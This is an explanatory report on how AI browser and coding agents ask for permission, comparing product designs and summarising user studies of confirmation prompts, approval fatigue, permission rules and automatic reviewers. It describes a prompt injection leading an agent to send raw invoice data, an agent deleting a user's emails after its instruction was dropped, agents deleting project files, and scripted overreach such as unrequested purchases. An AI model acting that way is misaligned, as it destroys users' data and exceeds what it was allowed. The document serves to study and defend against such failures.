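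Gemini in Chrome asks the user to review a plan and click "Start Task". It also needs permission to sign in with a saved password, but the user can keep that permission active for a site, so later sign-ins there can be automatic.

Google's promises about purchases and messages are weaker. In December 2025, Parker wrote that the agent would "try to pause" before such actions and get permission or have the user complete the step. When the feature launched in January, 9to5Google (2026) reported that users had to press the buy or post button themselves. By August, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* said only that Gemini "may" hand the final step of a financial transaction to the user and "aims to" ask before sending messages, submitting forms or modifying data. It also said that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission. Users should plan around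 this last version because it accounts for cases where the model doesn't recognize a purchase.

Chrome also has a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that compares a short description of each proposed action with the user's goal before the browser carries it out. If the task is to check a delivery date and the agent proposes clicking "Cancel order", the critic should veto the click. The agent then gets feedback and plans again, and after repeated vetoes it can return control to the user.

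The critic doesn't read web pages, for the same reason that Chrome's check on new sites doesn't. It therefore has less information and might approve a legitimate order without noticing that the delivery address is wrong. Wang and colleagues found no product that used a model to check actions against the user's intent. Chrome's critic appears to do that, so their finding can hold only for the products in their sample.

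OpenAI's tools mainly ask the user to approve apps and websites. In June 2026, its Codex agent asked before using each desktop app, and the user could choose "Always allow" to skip the question in future. OpenAI warned that Codex could act on pages where the user was already signed in, and that sites might treat its approved clicks as the user's own.

The OpenAI extension for Chrome prompted the user about each new website, and the user could allow it for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. A setting called "always allow browser content" turned off these prompts for all websites, and OpenAI labelled it an elevated risk. Access to browsing history had no always-allow option.

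*ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave ChatGPT's extension control of open Chrome tabs on 15 October 2026. The extension only reads the tabs in Chat mode, but it can click and type in them in Work mode. ChatGPT's browser tools also ask about individual actions, which OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists as purchases, deletions, messages, changes to account permissions and sharing personal information. Before ChatGPT sends sensitive information, it tells the user what it will send, where and why, even if the user has already approved the website.

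| Product and date of documentation | What the user approves | Longest approval | Individual actions that still prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, August to November 2026 | Each action, a plan or a site, depending on the mode and panel | "Always allow actions on this site" | Downloads, sensitive information, authorizations |
| Gemini in Chrome, December 2025 to August 2026 | A plan, then certain steps | Saved permission to sign in to a site | Purchases, messages, forms, changes to data |
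| Codex in desktop apps, June 2026 | An app | "Always allow" for that app | Possibly sensitive or disruptive actions |
| Codex and ChatGPT in a browser, June to November 2026 | A website | "Always allow", for one site or all sites | Purchases, deletions, messages, account permissions, personal information |

### Approving a website or an app

Suppose the customer asks Codex for a delivery date and sees a prompt to allow Codex to use the shop's website. The customer has two actions in mind and the prompt shows only the site's name, but approving it allows all 12 actions in the account. The login had the same problem, so the customer has now approved the shop twice without approving any particular action there.

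Approving an app can give the agent wider access still. If the app is Chrome, the agent may be able to use the shop, the mailbox and every other site where the customer is signed in. Approving an app can also bypass rules about individual sites. Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026) cites OpenAI as saying that an employer's site policies don't apply when ChatGPT operates the browser through its desktop control feature instead of the extension.

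After the user approves a site, the agent may still ask for confirmation before a sensitive action. That request is the only one about the action itself, and it often depends on a model recognizing the action as sensitive.

A plan seems narrower because it describes the work. Software can easily check whether the agent stays on the listed websites, but an approach written in ordinary words, such as "find the order and report its status", is much harder to check, so the agent's own model may have to interpret it.

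Long-lasting approvals also accumulate. Wang and colleagues describe how each "Always allow" widens what an agent can do, often for a task that ends minutes later. They found only two products with any way to narrow permissions again. That count now seems either too low or based on a strict definition, since both Codex and Claude in Chrome let users remove saved approvals, though users still have to remember that the approvals exist.

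### Telling the agent to ask first

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that an agent had deleted her email after she told it to confirm before acting. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that can manage a person's inbox and calendar. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but after she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

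The size of the main inbox seems to have caused the failure. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software shortens the record of a long task, a step developers call compaction. Dataconomy reported that the large inbox set off a process that removed Yue's safety instruction. In *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026), Yue says it was a "rookie mistake" to rely on the prompts that had worked in the small test.

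Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was working on and killed its processes there. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes the agent's later reply that it had violated her instruction. The reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can generate an apology for breaking a rule whether or not the rule was in its context when it acted.

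The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes the event as a malfunction in which the agent ignored a critical safety rule. But the rule was only a sentence in the model's prompt. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a separate program was supposed to block deletions until Yue approved them.

With such a program, the model would have issued the same delete command, but the command would have waited for Yue to click "Allow". The emails would have stayed in the inbox even if compaction had removed her instruction from the model's context. This is why OpenAI tells developers to enforce confirmations in the application that carries out the model's actions. It says instructions to the model "complement these controls but do not replace them".

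Users can easily confuse a request to pause with an enforced pause. One of the sample prompts that OpenAI published with the October extension asks ChatGPT to fill in a registration form and "stop before submitting". This is a request to the model. ChatGPT may also have an enforced pause before it submits the form, but the prompt doesn't create one.

A product can also have a real "Allow" button but rely on the model to decide when to show it. On banking sites, Chrome uses software both to detect the risk and to stop the agent. Chrome also pauses before a purchase, but it may rely on a model to recognize that a purchase is about to happen. If the model mistakes the order button for an ordinary link, Chrome won't ask the customer to confirm.

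### Approving exactly what the agent will do

An enforced confirmation can still fail if the agent does something slightly different from what the user approved. Suppose the customer approves one pack of coffee filters for $24, delivered to their home. While they are reading the prompt, the page reloads and selects an old address. The agent clicks the same button, and the shop sends the filters to the wrong house. OpenPort's gateway guards against such changes on the server. For an agent that clicks, the software could make a similar comparison in four steps:

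1. Read the product, quantity, total and address from the checkout page, without relying on the agent's summary.
2. Show these details to the customer and keep a copy of what they approved.
3. Read the details again just before the click.
4. Click only if they match the copy, and accept the approval only once.

For an email, the details to confirm would be the recipients, the full text and any attachments. If the user approved only "email Nora the update", the agent could add the vet's appointment to the email afterwards and still be within the approval.

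OpenAI's sample code from November 2026 contains a simple version of this check. In one exercise, the model may click only on a control labelled "Show pickup details". The program checks the position of the click when it approves the action and again immediately before clicking, in case the page has changed. This would catch a button that had moved but not a changed total beside a button that had stayed in place, so a shop order also needs a check on its contents.

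In another exercise, the model makes a visitor badge for someone called Mira. The program lets the model type only the exact text "Mira" in the name field, but lets it click "Create badge" even if the field is still empty. The program checks the result, so it would catch the blank badge afterwards. A later check is good enough for a practice page, but after a real purchase the customer would already have paid.

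Neither Anthropic's permissions guide nor Google's help page describes a check that the executed action matches the details the user approved. The products may check this anyway, but a user can't count on it. Even after a careful check in the browser, the details could change in the brief time before the shop processes the order. Only the shop can prevent that, for example by rejecting any order whose total differs from the one the customer approved.

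### Confirmations in the shop account

Suppose the agent's software asks before every change in the shop account and never misses one. All 12 actions remain possible. The five that only read information need no answer, and the other seven now depend on the customer's judgement. (OpenAI has an "Always ask" setting for apps connected to ChatGPT that covers reading too, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. A similar setting for the shop would make all 12 depend on the customer.)

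Real products are less consistent. This table applies their published lists to the seven changes, assuming that the customer has told Claude to always allow actions on the shop's site:

| Change | Claude in Chrome | Gemini in Chrome | ChatGPT's browser tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place an order | Prohibited | Asks or hands over | Asks |
| Cancel an order | Not listed | Asks | Not listed |
| Change an address | Probably asks | Asks | Asks |
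| Add a card | Prohibited | Asks | Asks |
| Message a seller | Not listed | Asks | Asks |
| Change the password | Probably asks | Asks | Not listed |
| Connect an outside app | Asks | Probably asks | Asks |

"Not listed" means the company doesn't commit in its documentation to asking the user, though the product might still ask. "Asks" means the company intends the product to ask, though Google says only that Gemini aims to. For Claude, the important unlisted action is messaging a seller, because the customer can't take a message back. Claude might treat some messages as sensitive information and ask about those, but a customer who wants to check every message shouldn't choose "Always allow" for the shop.

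It helps to work out in advance which questions the task should produce. Checking a delivery date requires no changes, so the customer can refuse any request to make one. Reordering the coffee filters should produce one question about the order, and perhaps an earlier one about adding them to the basket. A question about connecting an app would be a clear sign of trouble. A wrong address on an order for the right product is much easier to miss, and if the customer clicks "Allow", the shop will send the filters there.

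## Whether people catch wrong actions when asked to confirm

A confirmation protects the shop customer only if they notice that the address is wrong. The most direct test of how often people notice such problems is *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026), in which 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests. Half of the requests were unsafe. The volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with the best of three alternatives.

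### A permitted email with forbidden contents

In the study's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains a prompt injection and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

Nothing in that request looks wrong. The agent is allowed to send email, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The user would have to know how the agent made the file several steps earlier to see the problem. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, unlike a local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, which is visible in the request itself.

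Their interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, puts the missing history into the prompt. It shows:

- the user's original restriction, word for word;
- the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a separate record of the agent's actions and not from the agent's own description;
- the combined effect, which here is that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor;
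- links to the recorded events behind that statement, with any gaps in the record marked as gaps.

The ledger doesn't tell the user that the request breaks the restriction. The user still has to compare the two.

### Four versions of the prompt

Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions in total. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

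| Prompt | What it shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | The same, plus the precise details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | The same, plus the user's restriction and every earlier step in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
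| Ledger | The facts in the full log, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger.

The ledger's advantage over the log is uncertain, because only 20 people used each interface. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger could be much better than the log or slightly worse. The evidence that the ledger was quicker, by about five seconds per decision, is firmer, though the interval for that estimate comes close to zero.

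Approvals of safe requests also fell, but only by about 6 points from the first interface to the last, compared with 31 points for unsafe ones, so a general reluctance to approve anything probably explains only a small part of the improvement. The volunteers seemed to understand the requests better with the ledger, answering 81.7% of the comprehension questions correctly, up from 57.1% with the conventional prompt, but they also found the work considerably more demanding.

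The ledger didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

### What 100 confirmations cost

Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which would be a terrible record for a real agent. Suppose instead that an agent asks for 100 confirmations and only 2 of the requests are unsafe. If users approve and refuse at the same rates as the volunteers, the results would be:

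| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved, out of 2 | Safe requests refused, out of 98 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1.1 | 8 | 27 minutes |
| Exact arguments | 0.9 | 10 | 39 minutes |
| Full log | 0.7 | 12 | 64 minutes |
| Ledger | 0.5 | 14 | 55 minutes |

The totals are the median time multiplied by 100. Real totals would probably be longer, because a few slow decisions can add a lot of time.

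Replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger stops about 0.6 more unsafe requests, but it takes another 28 minutes and the user wrongly refuses about 6 more safe requests. Each additional unsafe action stopped therefore takes roughly 46 minutes and nine wrong refusals. That is worthwhile if the action would send a company's invoices to the wrong person, but not if it would put the wrong coffee filters in a basket.

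The table also assumes that users stay as alert as the volunteers, which they probably won't. A volunteer who had just approved three requests had good reason to suspect the fourth, but a user who sees 49 safe requests for every unsafe one soon learns that "Allow" is nearly always right. Hossain and colleagues expect this habit to become the main risk when violations are rare. Such a user would probably refuse fewer than 14 of the safe requests but miss more of the unsafe ones.

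In another experiment, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic jobs, such as choosing the best candidate for a post, and an agent that the researchers had compromised. Nobody asked the participants to look for an attack, and only 8.6% noticed it, although 75.3% felt confident that they could spot the risks of AI. The participants were trying to finish a job, as ordinary users are, but they weren't there to judge requests, so the figure doesn't show how many would refuse a bad request at a prompt.

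### Approval fatigue

People who face too many prompts may approve them without reading them or turn them off. This is called approval fatigue, and it appears to have contributed to some losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports about coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, such as deleted or overwritten files. The others demonstrated an attack or described a weakness.

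A failure of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without confirmation, a setting often called "YOLO mode". In 31, the confirmation prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Six reports involved both.

A coding session can produce hundreds of approval prompts, and many of them show a command without showing what it will do to the user's files. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, for example, but approving it runs whatever code is in that script. People have little reason to keep reading prompts that don't help them decide. In one case, a user switched off delete protection so that the coding tool Cursor could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

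Public reports can't show how often confirmations fail, because people don't report the prompts that work. A failure in the user's review was also rarely the only cause. Mistakes by the model contributed to the problem in 168 of the reports, and weaknesses in the software that runs its commands contributed in 218.

### People overseeing agents that use a screen

The volunteers in the ledger experiment judged written requests, and the file reports concern coding agents. Two other groups of researchers studied people overseeing agents that operate websites.

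Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested whether a person and an agent together could avoid dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing the customer's data. The researchers built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI browser agent, doing the other eight. The researchers counted letting the recording play as approval and skipping the task as an objection.

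In 10 of the 16 tasks, participants avoided the dark pattern more often when overseeing Operator than when working alone. When the dark pattern was a pre-ticked box, the share who avoided it rose from 33.3% to 80.0%. In four tasks everyone avoided it either way, and in the other two participants did worse with the agent. When a site misleadingly suggested that they had to register, 40.0% avoided the dark pattern when working alone, compared with 25.0% when overseeing Operator.

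Much of the avoidance of dark patterns may be due to Operator rather than the participants. In an earlier phase without human overseers, Operator avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. When participants oversaw it, the avoidance rate was above 90% for each of those 11 but averaged 54% for the five. So people did worst on the tasks where Operator would normally leave the decision to them. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the percentages for individual tasks are rough.

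Watching the agent also seems to have narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. One participant said of the products the agent hadn't chosen, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Tang and colleagues found that participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked about it, for instance before placing an order, though people who are asked may still look at the wrong thing.

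In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined how well people check an agent's work afterwards. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using the research agent Magentic-UI. In the first study, one participant asked for a pizza and two side dishes. The basket on the website contained only two items, but the agent's log listed three, and the participant believed the log. Details read from the checkout page would have exposed the mistake.

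In the final study, participants judged finished answers, half of which were wrong. They used the ordinary display for some and a new one for the rest. The new display listed each requirement of the task with a mark, such as a green tick, showing whether the agent had met it, and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshot. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
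|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when the person found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when the person accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is 2 more correct judgements out of 48, which is no real evidence of improvement. The rise in false confidence is more worrying. The green ticks may have contributed to it, because they were based on the agent's own reasoning and appeared even when the agent had wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement.

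In the ledger experiment, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy better as the prompts became more informative. This may be because the ledger draws on a separate record of the agent's actions. But people saw only correct statements in the experiment. Hossain and colleagues accept that a confident but wrong statement could mislead people, and they call for a study to test this.

People who put effort into checking an agent's work can still miss its faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked the work of a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed the fault. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding faults varied widely.

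An agent can also agree a plan with the user before it starts. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of overseeing an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The agent took fewer problematic actions when the oversight included a plan, but people weren't correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. This suggests that a plan helps mainly by preventing bad actions, and that users who have approved a plan shouldn't expect to catch the remaining mistakes.

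### Letting software catch what it can

The record behind the ledger can also be used to block actions without asking anyone. Its monitor logs every tool call and tracks where each file came from. If the agent writes a new file after reading three others, the monitor treats the new file as containing material from all three. This is sometimes too cautious, but it means that renaming or copying the invoice rows doesn't hide their origin. Before a risky action, the monitor compares the result with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

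In a test on 120 unsafe actions, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Hossain and colleagues then used it as a gate that blocked every action it flagged or marked "unknown". The gate reduced the number of attacks in which one agent carried out unauthorized actions from 52 to 6 out of 120. The number of legitimate tasks the agent finished fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The results for a second agent were similar.

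The volunteers judged different cases, so their results can't be compared directly with the software's. Still, it makes little sense to ask a tired user about something that software can settle. The user's time would be better spent on the "unknown" cases, with the missing information listed in the prompt.

Such a monitor is harder to build for an agent that clicks through websites. The test agents used structured tools, which leave a clear record. A browser agent can read an address on one page and type it into another without creating a file, and the monitor would have to recognize that as copying. When the researchers removed part of the record, the share of cumulative violations that the monitor flagged fell from 86.2% to 63.8%. With the incomplete record, blocking the actions it could not classify left the agent able to finish only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks.

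### Which details are worth showing

Showing users the exact details of an action is the easiest improvement to justify. In the ledger experiment, it added about seven seconds per decision, and unsafe approvals fell by almost 12 percentage points. This supports showing the customer the full details of the coffee filter order instead of only asking "Place order?".

The user's own instruction also belongs there, because the user needs something to compare the details with. It is probably worth stating the consequence too when the risk depends on an earlier step. For example, if the page has selected an old address, the prompt could show that the customer's last five orders went somewhere else. A complete log is better as an optional view, because it took people longer to read than the ledger and gave them no additional facts.

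Showing all this at every step would bring back the fatigue, so the software has to be selective. If it picked out the 10 riskiest of the 100 requests, including both unsafe ones, then at the rates in the experiment the ledger would take under 6 minutes instead of 55, and the user would refuse about one safe request instead of 14. Unsafe approvals would stay at about 0.5. The main risk is that the software would classify an unsafe request as harmless and the user would never see it.

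Asking for confirmation less often should suit how people already behave. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% of respondents said they pay more attention to an agent when the work is important or risky. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often made people trust an agent more, apparently because the warnings made the agent seem open about its work. They conclude that a warning should interrupt the work and be easy to check.

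The timing of confirmation requests also matters. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared confirmation only at the end of a task with confirmation at selected points along the way. Their model chose these points by weighing the time spent checking against the time needed to redo work after a mistake. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with the intermediate checks, and 81% of participants preferred them. The participants knew they were there to find and repair mistakes, so the study is weak evidence of how well a distracted user would do.

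If changes are easy to hold back, the user can review them together at the end. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built, holds an agent's file changes as drafts, much as OpenPort does for accounts. It also shows the agent what each command changed. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and asked the user fewer questions.

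This wouldn't help with reading a secret or sending a message, because the user can't undo either. YoloFS therefore still asks before the agent opens sensitive files. Most of the shop's changes also take effect at once. For these, the customer can answer some of the questions before the agent starts, so that fewer come up while it works. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this approach with 18 actions, 7 of which were overreach.

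## Setting permission rules before the agent starts

A standing rule is an allow, ask or never decision that a user makes in advance for a whole kind of action, such as spending money, sending messages, deleting things or reading private data. Software then applies the rule the same way every time, which a person answering repeated prompts may not do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested whether people without a software background get this benefit. People who set their own rules blocked less overreach than people who approved every action one by one.

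### A simulated day with 18 actions

Yan registered the main analyses in advance and, in August 2026, recruited 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. Each participant supervised the same scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and evening tidying up. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. In the other seven, the assistant overreached by trying to call the airport, add travel insurance for $12, buy a $25 lounge pass, post publicly that the user was travelling, permanently delete an old timesheet, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

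Each participant used one of three designs:

- With approval of every action, 34 participants allowed or denied all 18.
- With automatic review, a model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10 to the participant. The 10 included all seven overreach actions. This group had 44 participants.
- With their own rules, 35 participants first chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five routine actions, such as searching the inbox, fitted none of these categories and ran automatically.

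| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Users' own rules | About 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for differences between the actions, Yan estimates that people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved everything individually (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between rules and automatic review is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People with rules saw about seven fewer prompts each, but setting up the rules took time, and the overall time saving was too small to distinguish from chance. The saving would presumably grow over a longer period.

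### Where the overreach got through

The 35 people with rules faced seven overreach actions each, or 245 in total:

| The user's rule | Overreach actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

The software applied every rule correctly, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and an "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the agent is working. They chose "never" for 16 rules and "allow" for 10.

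These participants approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for people asked to approve every action and 46.1% for people with automatic review. Part of that difference could come from selection, since a user who had chosen "never" for private data got no prompt about it to refuse. But selection can't explain why 60.4% of all 245 actions went ahead, compared with about 40% when people were asked about each one. Perhaps having set the rules made people feel that a request reaching them had already passed some check, but the experiment can't show whether that is the reason. Participants felt about equally in control in all three designs.

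"Ask" was often a sensible choice because the categories were coarse. Choosing "never" for spending would have blocked the unwanted lounge pass, but also the airport ride the person wanted. The choices for private data are harder to explain this way. 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although both actions in that category were overreach and "never" would have blocked them without disrupting the day's work, which participants couldn't have known in advance.

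People also changed their minds. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar situations. In 56 cases, a participant said the assistant should never do something, set an "ask" rule for that category, and then got a prompt about it. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

The simulation put nobody's money or messages at risk, so people may have been more relaxed than they would be with a real bank account. Assignment to designs was only partly random, because Yan added participants to the rules group after the initial recruitment. The initial random sample had only 16 people in the rules group but gave a similar result, with a gap of 25.0 points between setting rules and approving every action.

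Another difficulty is that some users may have welcomed the overreach. Nobody asked the assistant to call the airport, but 88% of the people who decided on each action individually let it do so, and it's hard to call that a failure of protection. The designs still differ when that action is excluded. For the other six actions, people approved 32% of the prompts when they decided on each one individually and 61% when they had set rules.

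Programmers seem to make the opposite mistake and write rules that allow too much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules covered any Python script, for example, whatever the script did. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit among a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff. Those users had dozens of permission prompts a day to get rid of, while Yan's participants had none when they set their rules.

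### Four rules for the shop account

Yan's four categories would cover the invented shop account like this:

| Rule about | Shop actions it covers |
|---|---|
| Spending money | Place an order |
| Sending or publishing | Message a seller |
| Deleting | Cancel an order, arguably |
| Reading private information | View saved addresses, saved cards, messages, and arguably the two order pages |
| None of these | Change an address, add a card, change the password, connect an outside app |

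Four of the seven changes have no rule, including the two that change access to the account. In Yan's simulation, actions outside the categories ran automatically, which was safe because the researcher had chosen harmless ones. In the shop, the same arrangement would let the agent connect an outside app without asking. The software therefore needs either a fifth category, for settings and access, or a default of asking about any action it can't classify, which Yan's working prototype has.

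A "never" rule for private information might also block the delivery check if the software classifies orders as private. The customer wouldn't discover this until the agent failed to find the parcel.

### Matching actions to rules

A rule about spending is useful only if the software can detect that an action spends money. Yan tested this separately on tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol. Three people labelled 120 tools by consequence, and Yan compared their labels with those produced by four automatic methods. A tool can need several labels, since a refund tool might both spend money and send an email. Exact agreement means that a method assigned all of a tool's labels and no others.

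| Method | Exact agreement | Main label correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the tool's description | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords such as "delete" | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Copying the labels of the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| Read, write or admin, as in many OAuth scopes | 16.7% | 75.8% |

The last method did badly because "write" doesn't distinguish sending a message from deleting a file or making a payment. Yan refined the language model's instructions using 20 of the tools. On the other 100, exact agreement was 69.0%.

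Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category to see how these errors would affect a user's rules. Using the model's labels, the rules let through 14% of the tools they should have stopped and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the first figure to 11% and raised the second to 7%, though the added cases in the second figure produced prompts. In most of the remaining errors, the model was confident in the wrong label.

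The test set deliberately included many difficult tools, so results for ordinary ones would probably be better. But every description was honest, and Yan didn't test malicious tools with descriptions that made them seem harmless. Yan had also checked by hand the labels used in the rules for the 35 people in the main experiment, so any labelling mistakes would add to the overreach that got through in that experiment.

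The classifier also labels the whole tool, not each request, so a tool that can both read and delete files gets the same labels whichever it is doing. When an agent clicks through a website, there is usually no tool description to read, so the software would need something like ceLLMate's sitemap to work out that a request places an order.

### Reusing an approval within limits

A choice between "always" and "ask" doesn't suit a user who would allow some cases of an action but not others. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, which is built for the Model Context Protocol and lets the user choose how far an approval extends when the agent asks for permission. ConLeash then reuses the approval only within those limits.

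ConLeash describes each request by four things: where the data comes from (l), where it goes (m), whether it is sensitive (t), and what the tool does to it (E), such as reading, writing or deleting. A new request runs without a prompt only if an earlier approval covers all four:

l ⊑ l′, m ⊑ m′, t ⊑ t′ and E ⊆ E′.

The symbols mean "falls within", and the marked letters describe the approved boundary. A request that goes beyond the boundary in any respect triggers a new prompt.

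Suppose an agent is answering a customer's question about a product and wants to search for prices. The user allows it to search the folder `/project/sales/`. The user has also set a fixed rule that the agent must never send files from outside `/project/` to external recipients. Later requests would then turn out as follows:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Search a subfolder of `/project/sales/` | Runs |
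| Search the whole of `/home/` | Asks, because the source is wider |
| Delete a file in `/project/sales/` | Asks, because the approval covered only reading |
| Compress a private file from `/home/` and email it to a customer | Blocked by the fixed rule |

An ordinary "Always allow" for the search tool would have covered `/home/` too. The last request fails even though the agent has changed the file, because ConLeash tracks sensitive data through each step. For emails, the user can limit an approval to certain attachments and recipients.

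Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people, most of whom used AI agents every day. Before the test, 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. Participants gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions when ConLeash let them limit its scope, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered the whole tool. ConLeash could then handle 41.9% of the agent's requests without asking. Participants also wrote 48 fixed rules in their own words. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of them but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

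This suggests that people will make decisions in advance if the options are narrow enough, which fits Yan's suspicion about coarse categories. It doesn't show that they blocked more overreach. A request outside the boundary prompts the user, and Yan's participants approved two-thirds of the overreach they were prompted about. The sample was also small, and its participants had far more experience with agents than Yan's.

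The technical results are stronger. In 50 real sessions recorded by six developers, agents made 1,435 requests, of which 291 went beyond an earlier approval. In one session, an agent that had been working in one project deleted a folder in another. ConLeash detected 278 of the 291, "Always allow" detected none, and Claude Code's automatic review stopped 6. The comparison favours ConLeash because its developers used its own definition of a boundary to count these requests, while automatic review looks for dangerous actions.

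ConLeash is slow because it first uses a language model to translate the request into its four parts, which takes 4.69 seconds. Checking the request against the rules then takes 8.2 milliseconds. Translation errors can also cause ConLeash to prompt the user unnecessarily or fail to prompt when it should.

### Automatic review by a model

Because agents produce so many permission prompts, many companies have a model answer them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer whose decisions they could do little to understand or adjust.

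Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how one such reviewer works. Fixed rules first allow edits inside the user's project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. A separate model reviews the rest. It makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, and reasons at more length only about actions that this judgement would block. The reviewer is given the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. Like Chrome's critic, it doesn't read web pages, and it doesn't read the files the agent opens either.

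If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The main argument for automatic review is that people review requests poorly. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code without knowing what the study was measuring. The software once replaced an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while automatic review blocked 89% of the same commands. Volunteers in the ledger experiment, who knew they were there to judge requests, refused 45% of the unsafe ones when shown a conventional prompt. Fatigue seems to explain some of the difference, since Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 prompts.

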